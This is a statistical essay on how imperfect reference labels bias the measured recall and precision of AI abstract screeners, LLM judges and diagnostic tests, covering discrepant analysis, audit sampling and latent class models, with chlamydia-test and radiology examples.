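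A systematic review tries to find every study relevant to a question, such as whether a vaccine is worth its cost. Reviewers search databases, read the title and abstract of each result to discard clearly irrelevant studies, and then read the remaining articles in full to decide which to include. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* advises that at least two people screen every abstract without seeing each other's ratings. Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews and guidance on writing them, considers this ideal but accepts a single screener if a second isn't feasible.

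An evaluator scores an AI screener by giving it the same abstracts and criteria the reviewers had and comparing its decisions with theirs. The relevant abstracts are the positive cases, and low recall is usually more serious than low precision. If the AI keeps an irrelevant abstract, someone will read the article and drop it, but nobody will look again at a relevant abstract that the AI rejected.

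Relevant abstracts are usually rare, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to recall. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) describes a model that rejected all 4,496 abstracts in one review. It was 96% accurate but found none of the 172 relevant abstracts. Only 24% of the 29 evaluations the paper examined reported all four counts of the two-by-two table.

### How often human screeners are wrong

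*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) analysed 25 reviews from one American research centre, covering 139,467 search results. Two people screened each abstract, and the article went on to full-text reading if either included it. The researchers counted a decision as an error if it conflicted with the final list of included studies. By that standard, 10.8% of decisions were wrong (95% confidence interval 7.4–14.1%). The rate ranged from 5.8% in haematology to 21.1% in primary care.

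Most of these errors must have been false inclusions. The final lists contained about 5.5% of the search results, and at least one of the two screeners had included each of these studies. So at most half the decisions on them, or 2.7% of all decisions, were false exclusions. The other 8% or more were inclusions that reviewers reversed after reading the full text. Many of these were probably reasonable at the time, since a careful screener includes a study when its abstract lacks a detail needed to judge it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poorly written abstracts may have caused some of the errors.

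Rechecking only disagreements misses any relevant abstract that both screeners excluded, because nobody read the article. The final list records the abstract as a correct exclusion.

*Updated Approach to Error Rates in Systematic Review Screening* applied the same method to newer projects, some of which used AI assistance, and to full-text reading as well as abstracts. The overall error rate was 3.5%, but the false exclusion rate was 10.9% (95% CI 4.4–17.4%), apparently as a share of the relevant records alone. According to the study, the final lists may contain more errors that went undetected.

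### Do AI screeners and people struggle with the same abstracts?

*Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (Cassell, Ologunowa and colleagues, 2025) tested a screener built on GPT-4 Turbo in a review of the cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal vaccines. Three people independently screened 160 abstracts, and another researcher settled their disagreements. The AI had a recall of 90% (107/119) and a precision of 86% (107/124) against the resulting labels.

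The human screeners had disagreed with each other on 22 abstracts. The AI was marked wrong on 6 of those 22 (27%) and on 23 of the other 138 (17%). A higher rate on the disputed abstracts is to be expected if people and the AI found the same abstracts difficult, but chance alone would have put about four of the AI's 29 errors among the 22, so the difference is too small to show much.

These 29 errors are all disagreements with the final labels. Any shared errors are among the 131 abstracts on which the AI and the labels agreed, which the researchers did not recheck. They had also revised the AI's instructions after checking its first round of decisions, which may have made the AI more likely to follow the reviewers' habits as well as more accurate.

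Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, compared language models with human screeners on more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews and sorted 108 disagreements by cause. About 30 came from terms with unclear boundaries or from abstracts that left out necessary information. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry, while the researcher counted any company that develops software.

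The researchers attributed only five of the 108 disagreements to human error. That may be too few, because in at least one of the reviews the people who explained the disagreements had also made the human screening decisions. A vague abstract can also lead a person and a model to exclude the same relevant paper, and the 108 would not include that error because the two agreed.

One of the six reviews rechecked only the disagreements. A researcher screened 162 papers on AI-generated software tests, compared their decisions with the models', checked the conflicts and settled on a final set. The reported kappa of 0.73 measures the models' agreement with that final set, and checking the conflicts could only raise the number of matches.

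### A thousand abstracts

Suppose a search returns 1,000 abstracts, of which 200 are relevant. An AI and a human screener each correctly classify 80% of the relevant abstracts and 80% of the irrelevant ones. The AI keeps 160 relevant abstracts and 160 irrelevant ones, so its true recall is 80% and its true precision is 50%.

The table shows how their decisions overlap if their errors are independent, and if they share twice as many errors.

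| Truth | Kept by | Independent errors | Twice as many shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Both | 128 | 136 |
| Relevant | Only the AI | 32 | 24 |
| Relevant | Only the human | 32 | 24 |
| Relevant | Neither | 8 | 16 |
| Irrelevant | Both | 32 | 64 |
| Irrelevant | Only the AI | 128 | 96 |
| Irrelevant | Only the human | 128 | 96 |
| Irrelevant | Neither | 512 | 544 |

Now another person rechecks every abstract that only the AI or only the human annotator kept, and makes no mistakes. The evaluator corrects the human labels to match and scores the AI again.

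| | True value | Scored against the human | After a perfect recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, independent errors | 80% | 50% | 86% |
| Precision, independent errors | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Recall, twice as many shared errors | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Precision, twice as many shared errors | 50% | 63% | 70% |

With independent errors, the recheck brings measured recall much closer to the truth but makes measured precision too high. Measured precision was correct at first because two groups of wrong labels cancelled out. Among the abstracts the AI kept, the human had wrongly rejected 32 relevant ones and wrongly kept 32 irrelevant ones. The recheck corrects the first 32 labels but leaves the second 32, which still count as successes for the AI.

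In general, let TP, FP and FN be the AI's true positives, false positives and false negatives. Let F be the number of false alarms it shares with the human, and M the number of shared misses. After a perfect recheck of the disagreements:

measured recall = (TP + F) / (TP + F + FN − M)

measured precision = (TP + F) / (TP + FP)

Neither score can be below its true value, and each is correct only if no shared errors affect it. If the errors in the example are independent, recall is (160 + 32)/(160 + 32 + 40 − 8) = 192/224, or 86%.

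Doubling the shared errors corresponds to a correlation of only 0.25 in each class. The AI is no more accurate than before, yet all four measured scores rise, and the number of disagreements to recheck falls from 320 to 240. An evaluator comparing two AI systems could easily conclude that the one sharing more errors with the annotators was better.

*Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, a Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research tutorial from the DESTINY project, makes the same argument with simulated data. Scoring an AI against human labels underestimates its performance, and scoring it after rechecking only the disagreements overestimates it. According to the tutorial, the underestimate is larger and the overestimate smaller when the AI makes fewer errors than people do.

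The effect of label errors on measured recall can be checked without the simulation. In the tutorial, two people who are each right 80% of the time label every text, and a third with the same accuracy settles their disagreements. The combined labels are right about 90% of the time. At a prevalence of 20%, an AI with a true recall of 84% would have a measured recall of 62% against these labels, and 86% after a perfect recheck of its disagreements with them. An AI with a true recall of 76% would measure 60% before the recheck and 80% after it. Before the recheck, measured recall is therefore 22 points too low for the better AI and 16 points too low for the other. After the recheck, it is two points too high for the better AI and four points too high for the other.

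The tutorial's printed results are less reliable than its argument. One line of code mistakenly scores the AI against labels corrected with the truth instead of labels corrected by another person. In one case, precision is 81% against the truth and 74% after a perfect recheck, which is impossible under the formula. The simulation also assumes that errors are independent, so it probably understates how optimistic the corrected scores would be in practice.

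Real rechecks are not perfect. If the third person in the 1,000-abstract example is also right 80% of the time and makes errors independently, the AI's measured recall after the recheck is 80% and its measured precision is 66%. The recall is correct only because the new errors happen to offset the old ones. If the third person sees the AI's answers and always defers to them, both measures reach 100%.

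Reviewers can also use this shortcut, rechecking only disagreements, for the screening itself. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, five teams each paired a human screener with an AI tool. A second person settled the 8% of abstracts on which the two differed, usually siding with the screener. The teams included 8% of all abstracts on average, while the reference review had included 10%. Even if all the teams' inclusions were correct, they missed about a fifth of the abstracts the review had included. The second person never saw abstracts that both the screener and the AI had rejected.

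### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Laboratory researchers call this shortcut discrepant analysis, and they argued about it in the 1990s. New tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, worked by copying the bacterium's DNA. The usual reference was culture, which means trying to grow the bacterium from a sample. Culture misses some infections, so a new test that found them appeared to give false positives. Researchers therefore retested the samples that were positive on the new test but negative in culture, and reclassified a patient as infected if the retest was positive.

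Hadgu (1996) questioned this practice in a *Lancet* paper, *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*. In *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, Lipman and Astles (1998) calculated the bias and found that it usually made tests look better than they were. Critics also objected to incorporation bias, because the new test's results helped decide which patients counted as infected.

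Green and colleagues defended the method in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. They concluded that it biased estimates of specificity, the share of uninfected patients who test negative, only slightly and generally less than using culture alone did.

A hypothetical example shows why they could be right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have chlamydia. Culture finds 70 of them and raises no false alarms. The new test finds 90 and raises nine false alarms, and the two tests miss infections independently. A perfect test then rechecks the patients who were positive only on the new test.

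| | True value | Scored against culture | After the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Specificity | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Precision | 91% | 64% | 91% |

Here the retest adds three points of error to recall and removes 27 from precision. The retest works well because culture produces no false positives for the new test to share. The case for retesting is weaker in abstract screening, because screeners are told to keep anything doubtful and so produce many false positives. It would be stronger if the reference labels came from reading the full articles.

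*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derived formulas for several methods, allowing for correlated errors, and found that discrepant analysis was the best of them in some scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues had warned that neither the original scores nor the corrected ones are always closer to the truth. An evaluator who has rechecked only the disagreements cannot tell which scores are closer.

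### What the FDA decided

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, asked its advisory panels about the problem in 1998 and published draft guidance in 2003. Its final *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls rechecking only the disagreements "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the bias.

Its worked example has 220 patients, 51 of them with the condition. A new test and an older comparison test agree on 211 patients, but both are wrong on seven of these. They miss six patients with the condition and raise one false alarm together. An evaluator who rechecks only the nine disagreements gets these scores:

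| | True value | Scored against the older test | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 44/51 = 86% | 40/44 = 91% | 45/46 = 98% |
| Precision | 44/45 = 98% | 40/45 = 89% | 45/45 = 100% |

The recheck increases the overestimate of recall from five points to 12. The new test missed seven patients, but only one of those misses is on record after the recheck, because the older test missed the other six too.

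The guidance points out that even a coin toss would improve apparent agreement, because rechecking only the disagreements can add agreements but never remove them. In the 1,000-abstract example with independent errors, settling every disagreement by coin toss raises measured recall and precision from 50% to 75%. This leaves measured precision further from its true value than a perfect recheck would.

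The FDA advises companies to report the original, unrevised table. If the comparison test is not an accepted reference standard, they should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. To estimate accuracy without bias, they must use a reference standard to recheck at least some of the agreements as well as the disagreements. The guidance is not legally binding and covers diagnostic tests, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI that screens abstracts.

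Some laboratories still retest only the disagreements, a practice called discrepant analysis. The 2023 paper *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* compared a kit that detects eight infectious agents with earlier results on 313 specimens. The results differed on 53 specimens, and the researchers ran a third test on 52 of them. The third test used the same DNA preparation, so it could repeat an error caused by a poorly prepared sample. A 2019 review, *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, cautions that discrepant analysis may have inflated estimates for chlamydia tests on vaginal swabs. Other researchers have avoided retesting by fitting statistical models to the combined results of several chlamydia tests.

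### Auditing a sample of the agreements

An evaluator can correct the bias by also rechecking a random sample of the agreements. Hawkins and colleagues worked out the calculations and credit the idea to Meier, who suggested it in 1998.

The evaluator first sorts the cases into four groups: kept by both, only by the AI, only by the human, or by neither. Let N be the number of cases in a group, and r the share of rechecked cases in that group that turn out to be relevant. N × r then estimates how many relevant cases the group contains. With subscripts for the four groups:

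recall = (N_both r_both + N_AI r_AI) / (N_both r_both + N_AI r_AI + N_human r_human + N_neither r_neither)

precision = (N_both r_both + N_AI r_AI) / (N_both + N_AI)

This amounts to weighting each rechecked case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the evaluator rechecks a quarter of a group, each rechecked case counts as four. The errors need not be independent, because the recheck measures shared errors directly.

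Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with 3,000 invented specimens and a perfect recheck of 200 from each group:

| Group | Specimens | Share positive on recheck | Estimated true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on both tests | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Positive only on the new test | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Positive only on the reference test | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Negative on both tests | 400 | 15% | 60 |

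The new test's estimated recall is (1,710 + 240)/2,040, or 95.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 points either way. Scoring it against the reference test would have given 90%, and correcting only the disagreements would have given 98.6%. Applying the perfect test to a simple random sample would have taken about 1,450 specimens, instead of 800, to get an equally narrow interval.

The method also recovers the true scores when the abstract-screening example has twice as many shared errors. The evaluator rechecks all 240 disagreements, half of the 200 abstracts that both kept, and a quarter of the 560 that both rejected. On average, the sample of 100 kept abstracts contains 32 irrelevant ones, giving an estimate of 64 shared false alarms. The sample of 140 rejected abstracts contains four relevant ones, giving an estimate of 16 shared misses. Estimated recall is 160/200, or 80%,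 and estimated precision is 160/320, or 50%.

A single audit may not find exactly four relevant abstracts among the 140. If it finds two, estimated recall rises to 83%, and if it finds seven, it falls to 75%. Hawkins and colleagues give the variance of the estimated share of all cases that are relevant and belong to a particular group:

variance ≈ P² r(1 − r)/m + r² P(1 − P)/n

P is the group's share of all n cases, and m is the number rechecked in that group. The first term reflects the limited number of rechecks, and the second reflects the limited number of cases. For the abstracts that both rejected, the estimate is 16 abstracts, with a standard error of about eight. Nearly all of this error comes from the first term, so the evaluator can reduce it by rechecking more of that group.

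### When shared misses are rare

Relevant abstracts are usually much rarer than in this example, which makes shared misses harder to count. Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, and the AI and the human both reject 9,500. Rechecking the other 500 shows that 190 are relevant and that the AI kept 160 of these. The AI's recall is 84% if there are no shared misses.

If an audit of some of the 9,500 abstracts finds nothing relevant, the rest may still include relevant ones. If the evaluator audits a share f of the 9,500 and they contain M shared misses, the chance of finding none is about (1 − f)^M. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for M gives the largest number of shared misses compatible, at 95% confidence, with an audit that finds none.

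| Rejected abstracts audited, none relevant | Shared misses, upper limit | AI's recall, lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 93 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 74% |
| 2,460 | 10 | 80% |

After an audit of 300 abstracts, true recall could still be 27 points below measured recall. To rule out more than ten shared misses, the evaluator has to audit about a quarter of the group. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 0.9 minutes to screen an abstract and seven minutes to screen a full article. At those speeds, one person would need 37 hours to audit 2,460 abstracts, or 287 hours to read the full articles instead. In its 2003 draft guidance, the FDA warned that the required sample may be so large that it would be simpler to apply the perfect standard to everything from the start.

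Uneven sampling can save some of this work if the AI gives each abstract a score. The evaluator might audit the 500 highest-scoring abstracts among the 9,500 and a random tenth of the remaining 9,000, counting each relevant abstract found in the random sample as ten. This gives a more precise estimate if most shared misses are borderline cases. But if the AI and the human both confidently reject some relevant abstracts, the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted finds. Even if the evaluator finds nothing relevant among the 900 sampled, the low-scoring group could contain about 28 shared misses.

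Like the knee panel, the auditors should work without seeing any earlier decisions. The evaluator should also mix the agreements and disagreements so that the auditors cannot tell which are which.

Auditors' false alarms matter most in the large group of rejected abstracts. If auditors wrongly mark 1% of the 2,460 abstracts they check as relevant, they produce about 25 false finds. Scaled up to the whole group, these become 95 shared misses that don't exist, which would lower the AI's estimated recall from 84% to 56%. Someone should therefore read the full article behind each apparent miss before counting it. That does not help find relevant articles that the auditor also rejects, for example because their abstracts never mention the topic. To find those, someone has to read the full articles for a random sample of the rejected abstracts, including ones the auditor considers irrelevant.

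## Four chlamydia tests: estimating accuracy from several raters when the truth is unknown

An audit needs someone who can establish the truth about the sampled cases. Where nobody can, or where it would cost too much, researchers have tried giving the same cases to several imperfect raters and estimating each rater's error rates only from how often the raters agree. They usually use a latent class model, which treats the true status of each case as unobserved. Its estimates depend on the number of raters and on what the analyst assumes about their shared errors.

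### Two raters

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of animals they cannot see all at once. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and fish again later. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning can estimate the total number of clearings in the forest images, which contain 60 easy and 40 hard ones. The AI and the annotator each found 80 and had 70 in common, so the estimated total is 80 × 80/70, or about 91, while the true total is 100. Dividing the AI's 80 finds by this estimate gives a recall of 87.5%, the same inflated score that came from using the annotator's labels as the reference. The two scores always match. If n_A and n_H are the numbers of clearings found by the AI and the annotator, and n_both is the number found by both, the AI's estimated recall is n_A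 / (n_A n_H / n_both). This simplifies to n_both / n_H, which is the AI's recall measured against the annotator's labels. Capture-recapture assumes independent errors, so it reproduces the bias that correlated errors cause.

Two raters provide too little information to estimate their accuracy. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, counts only three independent observed quantities, because the four cells of the two-by-two table must add up to a known total. There are five unknowns: the prevalence and each rater's recall and false-alarm rate. Allowing for correlated errors adds the two covariances, c1 and c0, bringing the total to seven unknowns.

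| Raters | Observed quantities | Unknowns, independent errors | Unknowns, every pair may be correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |

If three raters' errors are independent, there are as many unknowns as independent observed quantities, so the data can't be used to test the independence assumption. With four raters, there are six more observed quantities than unknowns. This allows a partial test of independence, but it isn't enough to estimate a separate covariance for every pair, so the analyst still has to decide which raters might err together. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) reports that classical methods need at least four tests to allow for correlated errors.

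### How three raters can mislead

If two raters' errors are independent, their positive calls coincide more often than chance only because both respond to the truth. Over all cases, the covariance of the calls of raters i and j is then:

C_ij = π(1 − π)(s_i − f_i)(s_j − f_j)

Three raters give three of these covariances, and the model can solve them for each rater:

π(1 − π)(s_1 − f_1)² = C_12 C_13 / C_23

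The larger s_1 − f_1 is, the better rater 1 separates positive from negative cases. The prevalence and the remaining rates come from how often all three raters agree. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives such formulas and warns that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

If raters 1 and 2 share errors, C_12 is too large. It is in the numerator of the accuracy estimates for raters 1 and 2, so those estimates are too high, and in the denominator of the estimate for rater 3, which is therefore too low.

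Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, calculated how large this effect can be. In one set of examples, all three raters have a true recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The first two raters' errors have a correlation of only 0.2 in each class, but the model assumes they are independent.

| Prevalence | Estimated recall, raters 1 and 2 | Estimated recall, rater 3 |
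|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 75% |
| 15% | 97% | 84% |
| 40% | 93% | 87% |

The distortion is worst when positives are rare, because the raters' common response to the truth then contributes little to C_12. The shared errors increase C_12 by 59% at a prevalence of 5%, but by only 12% at a prevalence of 40%. At 5% prevalence, they also raise the estimated precision of the first two raters to 44%, when the true value is 32%.

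An AI and the annotator whose labels it was trained on could correspond to raters 1 and 2. The statistical model would then estimate that both are nearly perfect and count their disagreements with a second annotator, whose errors are independent, as that annotator's mistakes. If the two annotators share errors instead, the AI would look worse than it is.

Torrance‐Rynard and Walter (1997) concluded in the journal article that followed, *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, that the bias is often relatively small. They warned that it can be more serious when the disease is rare and the tests produce many false positives, as in population screening. When abstracts are screened for a literature review, relevant ones are also rare and false positives are also common.

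If all three raters share errors, they can all look better than they are. Spencer reports a comparison of three hearing tests given to 666 people, for whom a gold standard was also available. The latent class model estimated the first test's recall at 84% and its false-alarm rate at 13%, but measured against the gold standard, the figures were 66% and 40%. Combined with the prevalence estimated in each analysis, these rates give the test a precision of 88% under the model and 55% against the gold standard. According to Spencer, this happens because the model sorts people into the two groups that best account for the agreement among the tests, and these need not be the people with and without hearing loss.

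### A second population instead of a third rater

In 1980, Hui and Walter proposed a way to estimate accuracy with only two raters by using two populations with different prevalences. Each population provides three observed quantities, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, made up of the two prevalences and the raters' four error rates, which the method assumes are the same in both populations. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep and goats, lists the assumptions as constant error rates, different prevalences, and independent errors given the true status.

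Spencer describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair applied the model to 411 American burglary and car-theft trials in which both the judge and the jury had given a verdict. They treated the two crimes as two populations with different shares of guilty defendants. Under the model, juries acquitted an estimated 19% of guilty defendants and judges only 1%. The estimated rate at which judges would convict innocent defendants was 0%, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

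Spencer questions whether the error rates are constant, because cases differ in the strength of their evidence. Misleading evidence could also lead the judge and the jury to the same wrong verdict, and the model would count their agreement as a sign of accuracy. An evaluator who used X-rays from a screening programme and a specialist clinic as the two populations would have similar problems. Disease at the clinic is likely to be more advanced and easier to see, so recall would differ between the two populations. The AI and the radiologist would also probably miss the same early cases in both places.

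### The chlamydia data

Kadane (2026), in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, analysed results from 3,551 patients who had each taken four chlamydia tests. Two of the tests, the ligase chain reaction (LCR) and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), copy the bacterium's DNA. The other two are a DNA probe, which detects the DNA without copying it, and culture. All four tests were negative for 3,043 patients and positive for 210. The information about how the tests differ comes from the other 298 patients, for whom the tests disagreed.

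Kadane's method starts with a guess at each patient's probability of infection. It uses these probabilities to randomly label each patient infected or uninfected, draws error rates for each test that are consistent with the labels, and uses those rates to update the probabilities. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a range of plausible values for each error rate. The same counts would fit equally well if every test were reversed, so that a positive result meant no infection. Kadane rules this out by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

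The most important assumption is which tests can err together. Kadane allows this for LCR and PCR, because both work by copying DNA, but treats the probe and culture as independent of them and of each other. This choice follows *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, in which Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang had analysed the same data.

The paper gives results only for this assumption, but it prints the counts, so we can fit other models to them. The table compares Kadane's recall estimates with maximum-likelihood estimates from two alternative models. One treats all four tests as independent, and the other lets the probe and culture err together, for example because both miss infections with few bacteria.

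| Test | All four independent | LCR and PCR may err together (Kadane) | Probe and culture may err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCR | 89% | 87% | 92% |
| PCR | 84% | 81% | 86% |
| DNA probe | 69% | 81% | 67% |
| Culture | 81% | 95% | 79% |

Depending on the model, culture is either the best of the four tests or worse than both LCR and PCR. Precision also varies by model, and for LCR it is 91% in the first, 76% in Kadane's and 93% in the third.

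Most of the difference comes from 59 patients who were positive on LCR and PCR but negative on the other two tests. In Kadane's model, only about two of them are infected, and LCR and PCR both gave false alarms on the rest. In the third model, nearly all 59 are infected, and the probe and culture both missed them. The independence model also classifies nearly all of them as infected, because two independent false alarms on the same patient would be rare.

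With four tests, an analyst can at least reject the independence model, which predicts about 18 patients with this pattern of results when there were actually 59. The other two models both predict about 59. Their predictions differ by less than one patient for each of the 16 possible patterns, so no statistic based on these counts could show which model is right.

Kadane's 95% interval for the recall of culture runs from 92% to 97%. It was calculated with the grouping of the tests fixed, so it excludes a recall of 79%, which fits the data about as well. Kadane acknowledges that other groupings could give rather different results.

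Outside evidence favours the third model. *Molecular Diagnosis of Sexually Transmitted Chlamydia trachomatis in the United States*, a laboratory review, calls the recall of culture "greatly inferior" to that of tests that amplify DNA. But part of the disagreement may be about what counts as infected, since Dendukuri and colleagues point out that tests based on different biology measure different things. Culture needs living bacteria, whereas a DNA test could also detect dead ones. If a patient has only dead bacteria, a positive DNA test would be correct if the target is DNA but a false alarm if the target is a current infection.

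### Checking the truth for a few cases

*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that this is a general problem. A model with the wrong pattern of correlated errors can give biased estimates of recall, specificity and prevalence, and with few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish it from the right one. Adding a few more raters is unlikely to solve this. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of methods for evaluating schistosomiasis tests, reports that the two main types of model are typically very difficult to distinguish with ten tests or fewer.

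In *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), Albert and Dodd then asked what would happen if researchers knew the truth for some of the cases. According to the US National Institutes of Health, they found that verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern of correlation.

In the chlamydia data, establishing the truth for ten of the 59 disputed patients could be enough to choose between Kadane's model and the third model. Kadane's model predicts that none or one of the ten would be infected, and the third model predicts about ten. The check could not rely on another test that copies DNA, because such a test could repeat the errors of LCR and PCR.

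Like discrepant analysis, checking only disputed patients would not reveal infections that all four tests miss. All three models estimate fewer than one such infection among the 3,043 patients who tested negative on everything. That estimate comes from the models' assumptions about shared errors, because the counts would be the same if 50 of these patients carried a strain that none of the tests could detect.

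When no verification is possible, a latent class model may still be better than treating one rater as perfect. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 patients, 1,000 times for each scenario. Four of the tests were alike and could share errors, and the fifth resembled culture. When the four shared misses but the model assumed independence, the 95% interval for the fifth test's specificity contained the true value in 8% of simulations. A model that allowed for the shared misses raised this to 97%. Treating the fifth test as perfect was worse than assuming independence, and made the specificity of the other four look 10 to 20 points too low.

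Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for correlated errors even when researchers are unsure whether there are any, because doing so makes the estimates only slightly less precise. However, their models had the advantage of correctly specifying which four tests were alike. The choice of model mattered more with real data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Estimates of the recall of culture ranged from 60% to 74% across six models of the same 320 Thai patients.

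### Asking a language model ten times

Evaluators who use a language model as a judge often ask it the same question several times because its answers vary. One could treat the repeated answers as separate raters and fit a latent class model to them. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this approach with seven open-weight models. Each model judged 250 answers to reasoning questions as correct or incorrect, ten times under each of three prompts. The study took human labels as the truth.

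The models mostly repeated themselves. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, among items with the same true status, then N ratings carry as much information as this many independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

On the 150 items with an even balance of correct and incorrect answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking more often adds little because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. For a model with a ρ of 0.885, ten ratings are equivalent to 1.12 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.13.

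A latent class model that assumes independence treats this consistency as accuracy. If a judge accepts the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, the model classifies the answer as correct, since ten independent mistakes would be very unlikely. Zhang and Martinez compared the model's estimates with the human labels in 42 settings (the seven models, three prompts and two sets of items). In all 42, the model underestimated the sum of the judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, typically by 31 percentage points.

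People can repeat their errors too. Spencer describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about failing grades. A latent class model estimated that only 2% of those with a D or an F denied it on the first question, but the university's records showed that 26% did. Someone who hides or has forgotten a bad grade will probably deny it each time, and the model treats the consistent answer as correct.

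Zhang and Martinez propose a model with an extra parameter for the correlation. On the balanced items, its 95% intervals contained the false-acceptance rate computed from the human labels in 19 of 21 settings, while the independence model's intervals never did. But the new intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, often too wide to narrow down the judge's accuracy much. The new model also fails when the correlation is very high. In a simulation with a ρ of 0.9 and ten ratings per item, the two error rates added up to 25%, but the average estimate was about 6%, even though the simulated data followed the model's own assumptions.

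Verified cases helped here too. In the 35 settings where the judge accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones, revealing the human labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 points to 3. The researchers chose the labelled items so that their share of correct answers nearly matched that of the full set, which makes the improvement look larger than it would with a random sample. The labels did not help the model tell which of the remaining answers were correct.

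### Why similar annotators add little

The formula for N_eff also applies to different people, if every pair's errors are equally correlated. Five annotators with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above about 3.3. Adding one rater who works from different information may help more than adding several of the same kind. Switching to other language models helps only if they fail on different items.

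Annotators can also become more alike because of the cases they see. People who rarely see a positive case become more reluctant to label a case positive. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this with images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51% of those images on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting makes errors more likely on images that most students get wrong.

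Epping and colleagues argue that annotators' errors become positively correlated when the annotators see the same low share of positives. The miss rates alone don't prove this, because if reluctance to label cells cancerous affected every cancerous cell equally, the errors would still be independent. Two annotators who each miss 51% of cancerous cells would both miss 26% by chance. The errors become correlated if the reluctance mainly affects harder images, or if an evaluator combines batches in which annotators saw different shares of positives.

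The researchers then ran an experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. Of the images to be labelled, 20% showed cancerous cells. Users also received feedback on images with known answers, which were mixed in with the others. When 20% of the feedback images were also positive, labels based on nine yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%, so they had learned much of the annotators' reluctance to label cells as cancerous. Showing users equal numbers of positive and negative feedback images reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. Another approach kept the feedback at 20% positive but asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and used the images with known answers to correct both the individual and the combined estimates. The resulting labels missed about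 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the others.

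## Labels extracted from radiology reports: limits on the true score when the overlap of errors is unknown

A latent class model requires an assumption about which raters make the same mistakes. An evaluator can avoid this assumption by calculating the score under the smallest and largest possible overlap in errors and reporting the range. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) did this for AI systems that read medical images.

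Experts rarely have time to relabel thousands of images, but most images come with a radiologist's written report. A language model can extract a label from the report, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". The annotator is then a machine, but the arithmetic is the same as for human labels because it depends only on how often the labels are wrong and in which direction.

Language models are good at extracting labels from radiology reports. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o did this for reports on collarbone, elbow and thumb X-rays with an accuracy of 98.1% to 99.0%. But if the radiologist overlooked a fracture, a label that matches the report is still wrong about the patient.

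### What the simulation found

Chavoshi and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases at prevalences of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. They varied the labels' recall and specificity separately from 90% to 100%, and tested AI systems whose true recall and specificity were both 90%, 95%, 98% or 100%.

A perfect AI shares no errors with the labels, so wrong labels can only lower its measured scores. The table shows these scores when one of the labels' two rates is 90% and the other is 100%.

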